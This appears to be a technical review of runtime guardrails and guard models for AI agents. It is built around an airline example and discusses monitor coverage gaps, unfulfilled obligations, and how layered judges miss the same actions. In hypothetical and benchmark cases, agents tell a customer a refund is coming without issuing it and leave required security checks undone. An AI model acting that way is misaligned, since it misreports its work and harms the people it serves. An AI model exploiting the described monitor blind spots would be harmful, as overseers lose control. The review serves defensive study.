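ActPlane checked much less than the table suggests a kernel guardrail could, because such a guardrail checks only the events its developers have chosen to watch. Toyoda and colleagues write that the runs confirmed their predictions for every position. This claim is hard to reconcile with the test, in which ActPlane missed both kinds of tool call, although the table lists both as checked. The figure of 13 paths is better read as the maximum a kernel guardrail could check, which is how they describe it elsewhere.

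The test actions also used only four of the 15 paths: calls to remote tool servers, one kind of local tool call, direct operations by a tool inside the harness, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 come from analysis. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may not be complete. The results seem stable, since a second harness gave the same counts for the simplest gateway and two types of processor gave the same counts for most arrangements. But the study measured only whether actions reached a check, not how often the guardrails decided correctly or how they would fare against an attacker.

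### Combining coverage with meaning

A guardrail can keep the kernel's coverage if it is given the missing context. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are programs' requests to the kernel, before the kernel carries them out. It uses a prepared profile to settle common requests. A language model decides the rest, using the user's task and the current tool call to assess whether each request is necessary and safe. The system can therefore block one harmful request from a tool call and allow the others. To save time on repeated checks, the model can extend an approval from one resource to a group, such as all the files in a folder, but a mistaken approval then applies to files the model never assessed.

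*Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent so that everything it sends or receives passes through one monitor. This covers the agent's traffic whichever tool it uses, provided the isolation leaves no route around the monitor.

A guardrail may also need to observe actions it would never block. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation (being present to observe and evaluate an action) from enforcement (blocking or changing it). For instance, a guardrail present only at issue_refund could not keep the record of authenticate_user required to check the airline's rule about the order of calls. The paper argues that mediating every call spreads the overhead of observation across the run, since each observed step can inform several decisions.

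### Why some duties escape a monitor

Even a guardrail that checks every action can miss a failure to act. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a refundable ticket. The agent calls cancel_ticket, tells her that her refund is on its way and ends the run without calling issue_refund. Both actions were permitted, but the customer has lost her seat and hasn't got her money back.

Some monitors watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are requirements that some bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, there is some i such that no continuation of σ[..i] belongs to Γ. In other words, every violation has a point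 after which nothing the program does can make the run acceptable.

An agent that must not refund flown flights breaks that rule at the moment the money leaves, so a monitor can detect the violation then. The requirement that "the customer eventually gets her refund" has no such moment, because however long she has waited, the agent could still pay her tomorrow. A monitor therefore can't correctly flag a violation of that requirement at any step.

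Schneider also points out that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. A guardrail that blocked every tool call would satisfy every rule of the form "never do this", but the airline's customers would get no help. The fact that an agent never takes a forbidden action is therefore weak evidence that it is doing its job.

Watching one run of a program can't show whether it leaks a secret, because that depends partly on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a certain file, which also blocks some harmless runs. Tether's labels work in a similar way.

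### Checking a duty at its deadline

A deadline makes a duty checkable. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is a safety property because the wait passes the maximum at a definite moment, while "nobody waits forever" is not. The airline could require every refund to go out within seven days of the cancellation, and a program could look for unpaid refunds on the seventh day. Stopping the agent at that point would not help, because the refund would still be unpaid. The program would have to alert staff or issue the refund itself.

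The end of a run can also serve as a deadline. When the agent cancels a refundable ticket, the guardrail sets a flag called "refund owed", and a successful issue_refund clears it. The harness does not let the agent finish while the flag is set. This turns the missing refund into a forbidden action, ending the run too early, which a rule-based guardrail can block. The guardrail cannot block a crash, so the airline also needs the seven-day check.

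The airline could also delay the cancellation. *Kairos* notes that a monitor which can only release or refuse an action has to decide immediately, and so can enforce only safety properties. Its own monitor can hold actions in a staging area and check them later, when the agent asks to make them final. The airline could hold a cancellation this way until the refund is ready, then carry out both or neither. The monitor must tell the agent if it refuses a held action. Otherwise the agent might tell the customer that it has cancelled a ticket that is still valid.

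### How often agents leave duties unfulfilled

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such omissions in coding agents. It uses "obligation" to mean a safety-critical action that a task requires but the agent has not performed. In one case, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The agent finished when the feature worked, without making the server reject expired logins.

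To estimate how common this is, they examined runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents' code works and whether it is secure. Among runs of the model GLM-5.3 that produced working code, 57% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these labels. The distinction partly depends on wording. For example, code that accepts expired logins lacks a check, but writing such insecure code could also be described as a forbidden action. The results still give good reason to think that a guardrail that looks only for forbidden actions would miss many of the failures.

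Feng and colleagues then tested whether models could identify the missing actions. They assembled 240 coding runs, half with unfulfilled obligations (2.8 per run on average) and half with none. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels and two experienced software engineers corrected them. Of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the obligations, 49%. No model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs with unfulfilled obligations. Three models built as guardrails found at most 6% of the obligations, which is unsurprising given that their training focused on recognising harmful content or forbidden actions.

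Models found obligations less reliably when they arose early. Five of the models found an average of 43% of obligations when the earliest arose within the last four actions, and 25% when more than 16 actions followed it. The share also fell from 58% in runs with one obligation to 24% in runs with five. If a deployer knows its agent's obligations in advance, it therefore seems better to have code record each one as it arises than to have a model reconstruct them all at the end.

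The researchers also trained a small model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic runs. It found 58% of the obligations and gave a complete and correct list for 22% of the runs that had any, but it raised a false alarm on 11% of the runs that had none. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the training runs, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged which answers matched them, so some of the improvement may come from ObligationGuard learning how GPT-5.6 Sol identifies obligations.

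A further experiment is more convincing because software tests decided the outcome. An agent attempted 186 SusVibes tasks, and when it first tried to finish, the researchers gave it ObligationGuard's list of missing actions and let it continue. The share of solutions that both worked and passed the security tests rose from 6.5% (12 tasks) to 15.1% (28 tasks). A general reminder to check for safety problems raised it only to 8.1%, and a list from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 12.4%. With ObligationGuard's list, the share of solutions that worked barely changed, from 27.4% to 26.9%, and 22 of the working solutions were still insecure.

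The airline's problem is easier than this because many of its agent's duties follow from particular tool calls. Cancelling a refundable ticket creates a duty to pay the refund, and code can record that duty immediately. A model such as ObligationGuard, retrained for customer service, might help with duties that nobody has written down, such as warning a customer that cancelling one flight leaves her without a connection. If its false alarm rate were the same as on code, it would flag about one in nine faultless runs. The airline would therefore do better to use the model's list to prompt the agent to look again than to block the reply.

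## Should each use case have its own guardrails, or should one serve every agent?

Suppose the airline now runs three agents: the customer-service agent with its four tools, an agent that handles lost-baggage claims, and a coding agent that its engineers use to maintain the booking system. It could write separate guardrails for each agent or apply one guard model to all three. The evidence favours written rules for the first two, because the airline can list what they can do and what they must not do. It can't do that for the coding agent, so a general guard model is more useful there. But "one guardrail for every agent" can mean several things, some of which work well alongside rules written for a single agent.

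### Sharing the policy, the judge or the platform

A guardrail has three parts that agents can share. The policy sets the rules, such as a ban on sending passport numbers outside the company. The judge is the code or model that decides whether an action breaks the policy. The platform holds each action until the judge has decided, enforces the decision and writes the log.

The airline can share any of these across its agents without sharing the others. All three agents could send their actions through one platform, which passes issue_refund calls to the refund rule and the coding agent's commands to a guard model. Or one guard model could judge all three agents, each against its own policy.

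*Introducing any-guardrail* describes a Mozilla.ai software library that gives many guard models a common interface, so a developer can switch models by changing a name. According to the library's documentation for one of these models, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer supplies a written policy, the model checks text against it, and the library returns the result. The developer's own software then has to block the action.

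Arguments about unified guardrails often concern different parts of the system. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that code should check every requirement it can. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue for one guard model that works on many kinds of input, so that deployers needn't maintain several. The airline could follow both by using code for the refund rule and a single guard model for whatever the code doesn't cover.

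A shared platform is the easiest option to justify because it keeps all agents' records in one place and lets staff fix a fault once. But one fault can then affect every agent, and the platform may cover some agents much better than others, as a gateway does.

### Few benchmarks state their rules

Someone has to write a rule down before anyone can enforce it or audit an agent against it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, selected from 553 search results, that test the safety or security of tool-calling agents. For each one, they asked whether someone with the policy and a record of the agent's actions could show that the agent had complied.

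Hong and colleagues found that 85% of the benchmarks had no verifiable safety or security requirements. This includes 61% that gave the agent no safety or security policy and expected it to follow common sense, and 24% that stated only general goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining "unsafe". Seven benchmarks had verifiable requirements, but in two of those the requirements applied only to particular tasks. The researchers could not classify the remaining five.

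Domain-specific agents have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools they need for them. Five of the 25 benchmarks for these agents had verifiable rules for all of the agent's tasks, compared with none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents. Hong and colleagues conclude that people can write verifiable rules where tasks and tools are limited. That seems right, but a narrow domain does not guarantee that anyone will write them, since the other 20 domain-specific benchmarks had no such rules. The review also covers what researchers chose to test, which may differ from the rules companies have on file, such as the fare rules airlines wrote long before they had agents.

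Leaving rules unwritten can produce contradictions. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing "considering recent discussions", but in another task it is supposed to answer almost the same question, worded "after assessing recent discussions". Hong and colleagues found no single requirement that would fit both tasks. A guard model trained on such examples would have to learn the difference from incidental variations in wording.

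### How many of the rules can code enforce?

Hong and colleagues then examined the policies of the airline agent from τ²-Bench, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for electronic medical records, mostly sentence by sentence. After removing statements that placed no requirement on the agent, they had 126 requirements and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%).

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share of the enforceable ones that API validation covers |
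|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 47% |

API validation is a precondition check on a tool call, like the airline's refund rule. Hong and colleagues also classed three other methods as simple: rejecting output that does not match a tool's required format, asking the user to confirm through a fixed step outside the model's control, and showing a prepared message instead of one the model writes. These four methods covered 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only five requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of steps or tracking of where data came from.

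These figures partly answer the objection that separate rules for every agent take too much work, since most of the checks need little code. But writing them also requires knowledge of the subject, which may be the larger burden. Hong and colleagues left ten of the enforceable medical requirements out of their guardrails because they had no expert to tell them, for example, which dosage units suit which medicine.

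The other 33 requirements were of four kinds. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral, and others forbade invented information. Some set the order of the conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's. The rest depended on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it". Code could block the compensation tools until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but the tools would then stay blocked for someone who writes "I want paying for my ruined holiday". Hong and colleagues recommend model-based guardrails for important requirements that code can't enforce.

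The 74% comes from only three agents, and two of them account for most of the successes. Code could enforce 86% of the airline and car requirements but 60% of the medical ones. The medical policy was also artificial. GPT-5.2 wrote part of it, and the rest came from an automated hazard analysis, which lists ways a system could cause harm and derives requirements from them. Hong and colleagues regard the 74% as a cautious estimate because other kinds of rule might enforce more. But it counts every requirement equally, and breaking one that code can't enforce may cost a company the most.

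### What happened when the rules were switched on

In a third study, Hong and colleagues ran the three agents with and without rule-based guardrails. The full policy was in the model's prompt in every run. In the runs without guardrails, the same checks recorded violations but let the calls through.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
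|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the guardrails rejected every call that would have counted as a violation. This result follows from the design and doesn't show whether runs met the requirements that code couldn't enforce.

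The figures for completed tasks are more informative, because a common worry is that strict rules stop agents from doing useful work. Completion rose in every comparison, but the rise was statistically clear only for the car assistant and for the medical agent against the version with matching tools. The airline test had only 50 tasks, and chance could explain both of its gains. The safer conclusion is that the rules did not visibly reduce completion. After reading traces, Hong and colleagues suggest that rejecting a call often helped the agent, because the error message explained the problem and the agent then tried something permitted. This can help only if there is a permitted way to do the task. The household-robot rules of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, slightly reduced the share of safe tasks completed.

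The guarantee is also limited because, for six of the 16 airline tools, the guardrail required an extra argument from the model. For instance, cancel_ticket took a customer's identifier, which the guardrail compared with that of the ticket's owner. The comparison is exact, but it relies on the model to supply the right identifier. An airline would do better to take the identifier from the authenticated session.

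### When nobody can list the rules

These results provide little evidence about the airline's coding agent. It can edit files, run commands and open websites, so most of what it does has no equivalent of the refund rule. Hong and colleagues accept that specifying verifiable rules for such agents is far harder, and recommend domain-specific agents for high-stakes commercial work. If the airline's engineers still want a general coding agent, a guard model that applies a broad definition of unsafe behaviour is better than no check on actions that nobody foresaw.

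Consistency is another argument for unified guardrails. If three teams each write a rule about passport numbers, the rules will probably diverge. A shared policy prevents this without requiring a shared judge, since separate pieces of code can enforce the same text. A shared rule may also be wrong for some agents. An agent that files passenger lists with border authorities has to send out passport numbers, which a marketing agent should never do. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from medicine, where a filter for sexual content must still allow discussion of anatomy.

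Small teams have the most practical reason to choose a unified guardrail. A company with one developer can install a guard model in an afternoon, long before it could write and test rules for every tool. But the model may not fit the company's work. *Introducing any-guardrail* reports this as one of the biggest complaints about guard models, and attributes it to categories that don't match the company's risks or to company text that differs from the model's training data.

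### AgentDoG's taxonomy of unsafe behaviour

A guard model for every agent needs a general description of what can go wrong. *AgentDoG* organises this description, or taxonomy, around three questions:

- **Risk source:** where did the danger come from? There are eight types, in four groups: the user's input, information the agent observes, outside tools and services, and the agent's own reasoning.
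- **Failure mode:** how did the agent go wrong? Nine of the 14 types concern actions, such as giving a tool wrong arguments or acting without confirmation. The other five concern text, such as false information.
- **Real-world harm:** what damage resulted? The ten types include financial loss, loss of privacy and injury.

Earlier lists often mixed sources of danger with things the agent did. For example, they might put "prompt injection", meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads, beside "unauthorised access".

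The airline's wrongful refund shows why the separation helps. The source was the model's own reasoning if it overlooked the status "flown", or unreliable information if the booking system returned an old status. The harm is financial either way, but the airline needs a guardrail in the first case and a better database in the second. However, the taxonomy does not contain the airline's refund rule. A guard model that relies on the taxonomy can detect that an agent spent money carelessly, but it cannot identify this refund as forbidden unless the trace includes the policy.

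The AgentDoG team used the taxonomy to produce training data. For each example, they picked one type from each of the three lists and had language models write a matching run, drawing on about 10,000 tools. The agent failed in some runs and handled the danger safely in others. Quality checks removed almost half of the candidates, leaving over 100,000 traces.

The AgentDoG models were tested on ATBench, a set of 500 traces, half of them unsafe, with tools that did not appear in training. The usual score for such tests is F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged traces that were unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe traces that were flagged). The smallest AgentDoG model scored 93.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 90.7. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's conversation filter, scored 12.7 because it caught only 6.8% of the unsafe traces.

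AgentDoG was much weaker at explaining its verdicts in the terms of the taxonomy. A version trained for this task named the right risk source in 82% of unsafe runs and the right harm in 58%, but the right failure mode in only 32%. General models did worse on all three, and none exceeded 22.4% on failure modes. An airline could use AgentDoG's safe-or-unsafe verdict to select runs for review, but shouldn't copy its failure mode into an incident report. (AgentDoG also has a separate method for tracing an action to earlier steps, which belongs with failure attribution.)

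Even the verdicts may look better on ATBench than elsewhere, because the same process generated the training data and the test. On ASSE-Safety, a benchmark from another group, the smallest AgentDoG scored 81.2, slightly below the 82.9 of ShieldAgent, an existing guard model.

### How guard models cope with unfamiliar formats

The same danger, such as a leak of customer data, can reach a guard model as a user's request, a reply, a long conversation, a tool call in the middle of a trace, or a message between two agents. Pham and colleagues tested whether guard models trained on one of these forms could handle others. ATBench uses agent traces, PolicyGuardBench uses agent traces with a written policy, and DynaBench uses conversations with a written policy. The table shows F1, with calibration error in brackets. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

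| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 7.3 (38.9) | 59.5 (32.3) | 13.2 (41.3) |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1 (33.6) | 60.6 (46.3) | 65.9 (44.7) |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 (45.0) | 87.6 (15.2) | 72.0 (8.2) |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 60.5 (22.0) | 59.3 (45.7) | 75.5 (19.4) |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4 (7.9) | 64.8 (10.0) | 74.9 (5.9) |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 (–) | 81.8 (–) | 76.9 (–) |

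Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. If a guard model is 90% confident about each of 100 runs and gets 60 right, the gap is 30 points. The published measure sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps. If a deployer lets the guardrail decide confident cases alone and sends the rest to staff, an overconfident guard model will leave staff with too few cases to review.

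PolicyGuard is the clearest example of a specialised guardrail failing outside its own benchmark. It scored 87.6 on that benchmark, the best of any model, but 7.1 on ATBench. AgentDoG and DynaGuard scored about 60 or more on every test, so Pham and colleagues go too far when they write that each specialised model "collapses" outside its training format. UniGuard did not come first on any of the three benchmarks, but its average F1 was about three points higher than AgentDoG's. Its main advantage is its calibration error, which was the lowest on every benchmark.

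The ATBench column deserves particular caution. On a test where half the runs are unsafe, a model that called every run unsafe would score 66.7. In AgentDoG's own evaluation, Llama 3.1, a general model, scored 66.3 by flagging nearly everything. If Pham and colleagues used a similarly balanced version, UniGuard's 66.4 does not by itself show that it can tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Their scores for AgentDoG and GPT-5.2 are also more than 20 points below those in AgentDoG's evaluation. Differences in the benchmark version or in how the traces were presented might explain the gap, but the two sets of scores are clearly not interchangeable.

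### How UniGuard learns from several versions of one case

Pham and colleagues started with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent traces and traces of several agents working together. Together with the original prompts and replies, the rewrites made up 8,482 training examples. They then trained a small existing guard model on three goals at once.

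The model learns to label each example safe or unsafe. It also learns to give similar internal representations to different versions of a case with the same label, and different ones to unrelated cases. This second task, called contrastive learning, encourages the model to respond to the danger and ignore the format. Without it, average F1 fell by 20.5 points.

The remaining goal concerns confidence. Let c be the model's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case, and r the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions with that label. The penalty is:

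0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.70, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.2², or 0.008. If the values are swapped, it is 0.004. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence because a person can review a low-confidence case, whereas a confident mistake goes through without review. Removing this penalty barely changed F1 but raised calibration error by 18 to 28 points.

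They also tested how many cases would be left for staff to review. They used their own development data to set a confidence threshold at which the guard model should decide at least 80% of cases alone. On ATBench, the model decided 73% of cases alone when trained with the penalty and only 34% without it. The version without the penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it decided (87.5 against 75.0), so an airline might prefer it for irreversible payments. But staff would then have to review about two in three cases, when the airline had planned for one in five.

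UniGuard is unified across formats, but that does not make it suitable for every company. Its training cases are few and partly synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that it can handle new domains, tools or policies. One of their experiments also supports using specific guardrails. When they added policies from PolicyGuardBench's training data, UniGuard's score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, while its other two scores rose by less than half a point.

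### Guard models that read the policy

A unified judge can still apply a specific policy if the deployer supplies the policy's text with each case. Hoover and colleagues motivate this approach with the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. Fixed categories like Llama Guard's do not cover such a mistake.

DynaGuard's training data began with about 500 handwritten rules, which language models expanded to 5,000. These were combined into 40,000 policies, and language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot kept or broke each policy. GPT-4o labelled the conversations by judging one rule at a time, because general models do this better than they judge a whole policy. Human reviewers agreed closely with the labels on 743 of the harder examples (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

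The test set had 543 conversations and used rules that did not appear in training. The largest DynaGuard model outperformed GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, while Llama Guard 3 scored only 13.1 even with the policy in its instructions. DynaGuard can answer immediately or reason first, and answering immediately lowered its F1 score by only 1.3 points. It can also explain which rule a reply broke, so that the chatbot can correct itself.

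The airline could therefore give DynaGuard its rule about "a serious failure of service" without collecting thousands of examples. But DynaGuard judges dialogue, and in tests by Pham and colleagues it scored much lower on agent traces than on conversations. Before using it on tool calls, the airline would have to test it on its own traces and make sure the input included facts such as the flight's status.

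OpenAI released two larger models of this kind in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal version. The measure is strict, because a model that was right 90% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would get all of seven policies right only 48% of the time. But a long policy also seems to make the task harder. Hoover and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3, a general model, fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

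Knowing which rules an agent broke is more useful than knowing only that it broke one. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains guard models to identify every rule that an agent's behaviour violated. Its training data includes pairs in which a change to the policy or to the agent's action changes which rules are violated, so the model has to take both into account.

OpenAI acknowledges that its gpt-oss-safeguard models can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that they take time and computing power to reason through a policy. The company's internal system uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the reasoning model should examine, and sometimes runs that model after the content has gone out. The airline could check the tone of its replies that way, but it would have to check refunds before the money left. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends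 the models for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where a clear explanation matters more than speed.

The explanations need checking too. OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content that does not reflect the policy they were given. An auditor can use this reasoning as a lead, but it does not prove which rule the model applied. If code compares the flight's status with "flown", the auditor can read the exact rule in the code.

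### A shared core with local additions

An organisation with many agents can also share some guardrails across all of them and add others where a subject requires them. NASA IMPACT's *General safety + science-specific guardrails* describes this arrangement for a collection of scientific agents. Every agent reuses ready-made safety components, including Granite Guardian, a model that checks for harmful content, bias, attempts to override an agent's instructions, and answers not supported by the documents the agent retrieved.

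Components for science sit on top of these. FactReasoner splits an agent's output into separate claims, scores the evidence for each and flags unsupported ones before the output reaches the user. Risk Agent is a language-model judge that classifies risks using two lists, a general one from IBM and one that NASA wrote for scientific literature. Teams choose components when they design an agent, run them during development and keep them running after deployment. NASA IMPACT calls the components composable, and the added ones are specific to science but not to a single agent. The description gives no error rates, so it is evidence that an organisation finds the arrangement workable, but not that the arrangement catches more mistakes.

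The airline could build something similar. Its core would confirm a customer's identity before any agent discloses personal data, screen messages for abuse and log every action. This would address the worry about consistency, while the refund rule would apply only to agents that can issue refunds, not to the coding agent. Agents with unusual duties would still need exceptions to the core, like the one that sends passport numbers to border authorities. The airline should write that exception into that agent's policy and keep the ban for the others.

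### Matching the design to the agent

The customer-service agent is the best candidate for its own rules because it has only four tools, its worst mistakes are identifiable tool calls, and the airline already has written rules for its human staff. A model that reads the policy can handle exceptions that depend on what the customer says happened.

The baggage agent depends more on interpretation. Code can confirm that the passenger was on the flight and cap the payment, but a person or a model has to decide whether the airline's terms cover a violin in a soft case. A policy-reading model suits the airline at first, when it has a policy but few labelled claims. After some years it may have tens of thousands of decided claims, and a classifier trained on them could then be faster and more accurate.

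For the coding agent, the airline would do better to combine a guard model trained on many kinds of agent traces with a few strict rules against known disasters, such as deleting the live booking database. A small company might start the same way with all its agents, then write a rule for each tool that can do irreversible damage, beginning with the one that moves the most money.

The airline can also change the agent to suit the guardrail. It could deny the coding agent direct access to the live booking system and give it one tool, deploy_change, that runs only when code confirms that the tests have passed and an engineer has approved the change. The agent could still experiment freely on a test copy, where a general guard model is probably enough.

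## What happens when several guardrails are combined?

Suppose the airline puts two guardrails on issue_refund, the rule that looks up the flight's status and a language-model judge that reads the conversation. A customer whose seat was broken asks for her money back after the flight. The rule blocks the refund because she has flown, while the judge would allow it because the airline makes exceptions for a serious failure of service. How the airline combines the two verdicts into one decision will affect how many wrong refunds go out and how many customers wait for money it owes them.

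### Ways to combine verdicts

The strictest method blocks an action if any guardrail rejects it. A majority vote blocks it only if more than half of the guardrails reject it. A priority order uses the verdict of the highest-ranked guardrail that returns one, so the airline could rank a supervisor's recorded approval above the flight-status rule.

Guardrails can examine an action in parallel or one after another. If each guardrail can only allow or block the action, and one block is enough to stop it, both arrangements give the same decision and differ only in running cost and delay.

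A deployer can save money by running a cheap check on every action and a costly one on only some. The effect on errors depends on which actions get the second check. If the judge sees only the refunds that the rule blocked, it can correct false alarms but not misses, as with the second stage of Claude Code's judge. If it sees only the refunds that the rule allowed, it can catch misses but adds false alarms of its own.

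*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that sends a judge the actions its rules can't settle, and lets the judge change the outcome only when it is confident. On 630 test actions, adding the judge cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%. In an earlier version, a judge that reviewed every action had raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. However, the 6.1% figure makes the rules look better than they are. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) explains that when one of these actions exposed a missing rule, the project team added the rule and kept the action in the test.

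### How policy languages settle conflicts

Designers of access-control software faced the same problem long before agents existed. XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, lets policy writers choose a "combining algorithm". Under deny-overrides, one denial outweighs any number of permissions, and permit-overrides does the reverse. First-applicable uses the first rule in the list that covers the request, so moving a rule up the list can change the result. Only-one-applicable produces an error if two policies cover the same request.

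Cedar, a newer language from Amazon, offers no such choice. It allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. A new permission therefore can't cancel an existing prohibition, as in Tether's policy. In Cedar, the airline would have to write the broken-seat exception into the prohibition, so that it forbids a refund for a flown flight unless a supervisor has recorded a failure of service. This takes more care than adding a separate permission, but anyone who reads the prohibition also sees its exception.

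### When a guardrail rewrites an action

Some guardrails change an action instead of blocking it, for example by removing a passport number from a message. The order of the checks can then change the decision. Suppose one guardrail caps goodwill payments at £200 and another sends any payment above £200 to a supervisor. If the agent proposes £900 and the cap comes first, the customer gets £200 and the supervisor never learns of the £900. If the supervisor check comes first, the supervisor sees the £900 and can ask what went wrong.

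Rewriting can also remove a fact that a later check needs. For example, if a privacy guardrail blanks out booking numbers, the refund rule can't look up the booking. The refund rule should therefore examine the exact call that the harness will execute, after any rewriting, while the supervisor's check should examine the agent's original proposal.

Testing each guardrail separately may not predict how such a sequence behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a chat model, including some that altered the prompt. They estimated from each safeguard's individual results that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. They point out that a safeguard that alters a prompt changes what the next one examines. A deployer should therefore measure false alarms on the assembled system.

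### What the arithmetic predicts

Suppose three guardrails each miss 20% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the method of combination makes a large difference:

| Method | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guardrail alone | 20% | 1% |
| Any block wins | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three must block | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

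The 0.8% is 0.2³, since a harmful action gets through only if all three guardrails miss it. Of the airline's 40 wrong refunds a week, one guardrail would miss eight, and the three together would miss about one every three weeks. But if all three miss the same refunds, the second and third guardrails stop nothing extra, and eight wrong refunds still get through each week.

But false alarms add up when guardrails are combined. Five independent guardrails that each flag 1% of harmless actions together block 1 − 0.99⁵ of them, or about 4.9%. With 1,960 proper refunds a week, they delay about 96 customers, compared with about 20 for a single guardrail. Overlapping errors help here, because five guardrails that all flag the same refunds still delay only about 20 customers.

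A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts and on language models' reasoning and replies. One of the better-balanced models wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. Five independent guardrails with that false-alarm rate would together block about 38% of harmless actions. The benchmark covers text, so a guardrail for refunds could do much better.

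Most real guardrails fall somewhere between independent and identical errors. For two guardrails that examine the same action, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that both miss as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 20%, the guardrails jointly miss 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1.

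### The Swiss cheese argument

Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an error gets through only where the holes line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used this image to argue for several "independent and overlapping" defences around general-purpose AI.

In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the image to design guardrails for agents, based on a review of 32 studies. They define each layer by one or more of three things: the quality it protects, such as privacy or accuracy; the stage it checks, from the user's prompt to the final result; and the part of the agent it covers, such as its plans, memory or tools. The airline might have a privacy guardrail on customers' messages, a compliance guardrail on issue_refund and an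 accuracy guardrail on the final reply.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues write that different layers have holes in different places, so one layer often covers another's gap. That assumption most needs testing, but they did not test the architecture in operation. Their layers also do different jobs. Of the airline's three guardrails, only the one on issue_refund checks whether the refund is allowed. If it fails, the privacy check will find no violation, and the accuracy check may pass the reply because it correctly reports the payment. The 0.2³ calculation applies only to guardrails that all check for the same fault. Layers at different stages are valuable because they increase coverage, but they do not provide three chances to catch the refund.

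### How often do guardrails miss the same actions?

In *Evaluate the Stack*, Yang tested the independence assumption on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The guardrails were AgentTrust's 174 rules, which match patterns in an action's text, and four language-model judges.

| Pair | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
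| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The guardrails in both pairs had similar miss rates on their own, between 10% and 14%. But the pair of judges missed four times as many actions as the pair that combined rules with a judge.

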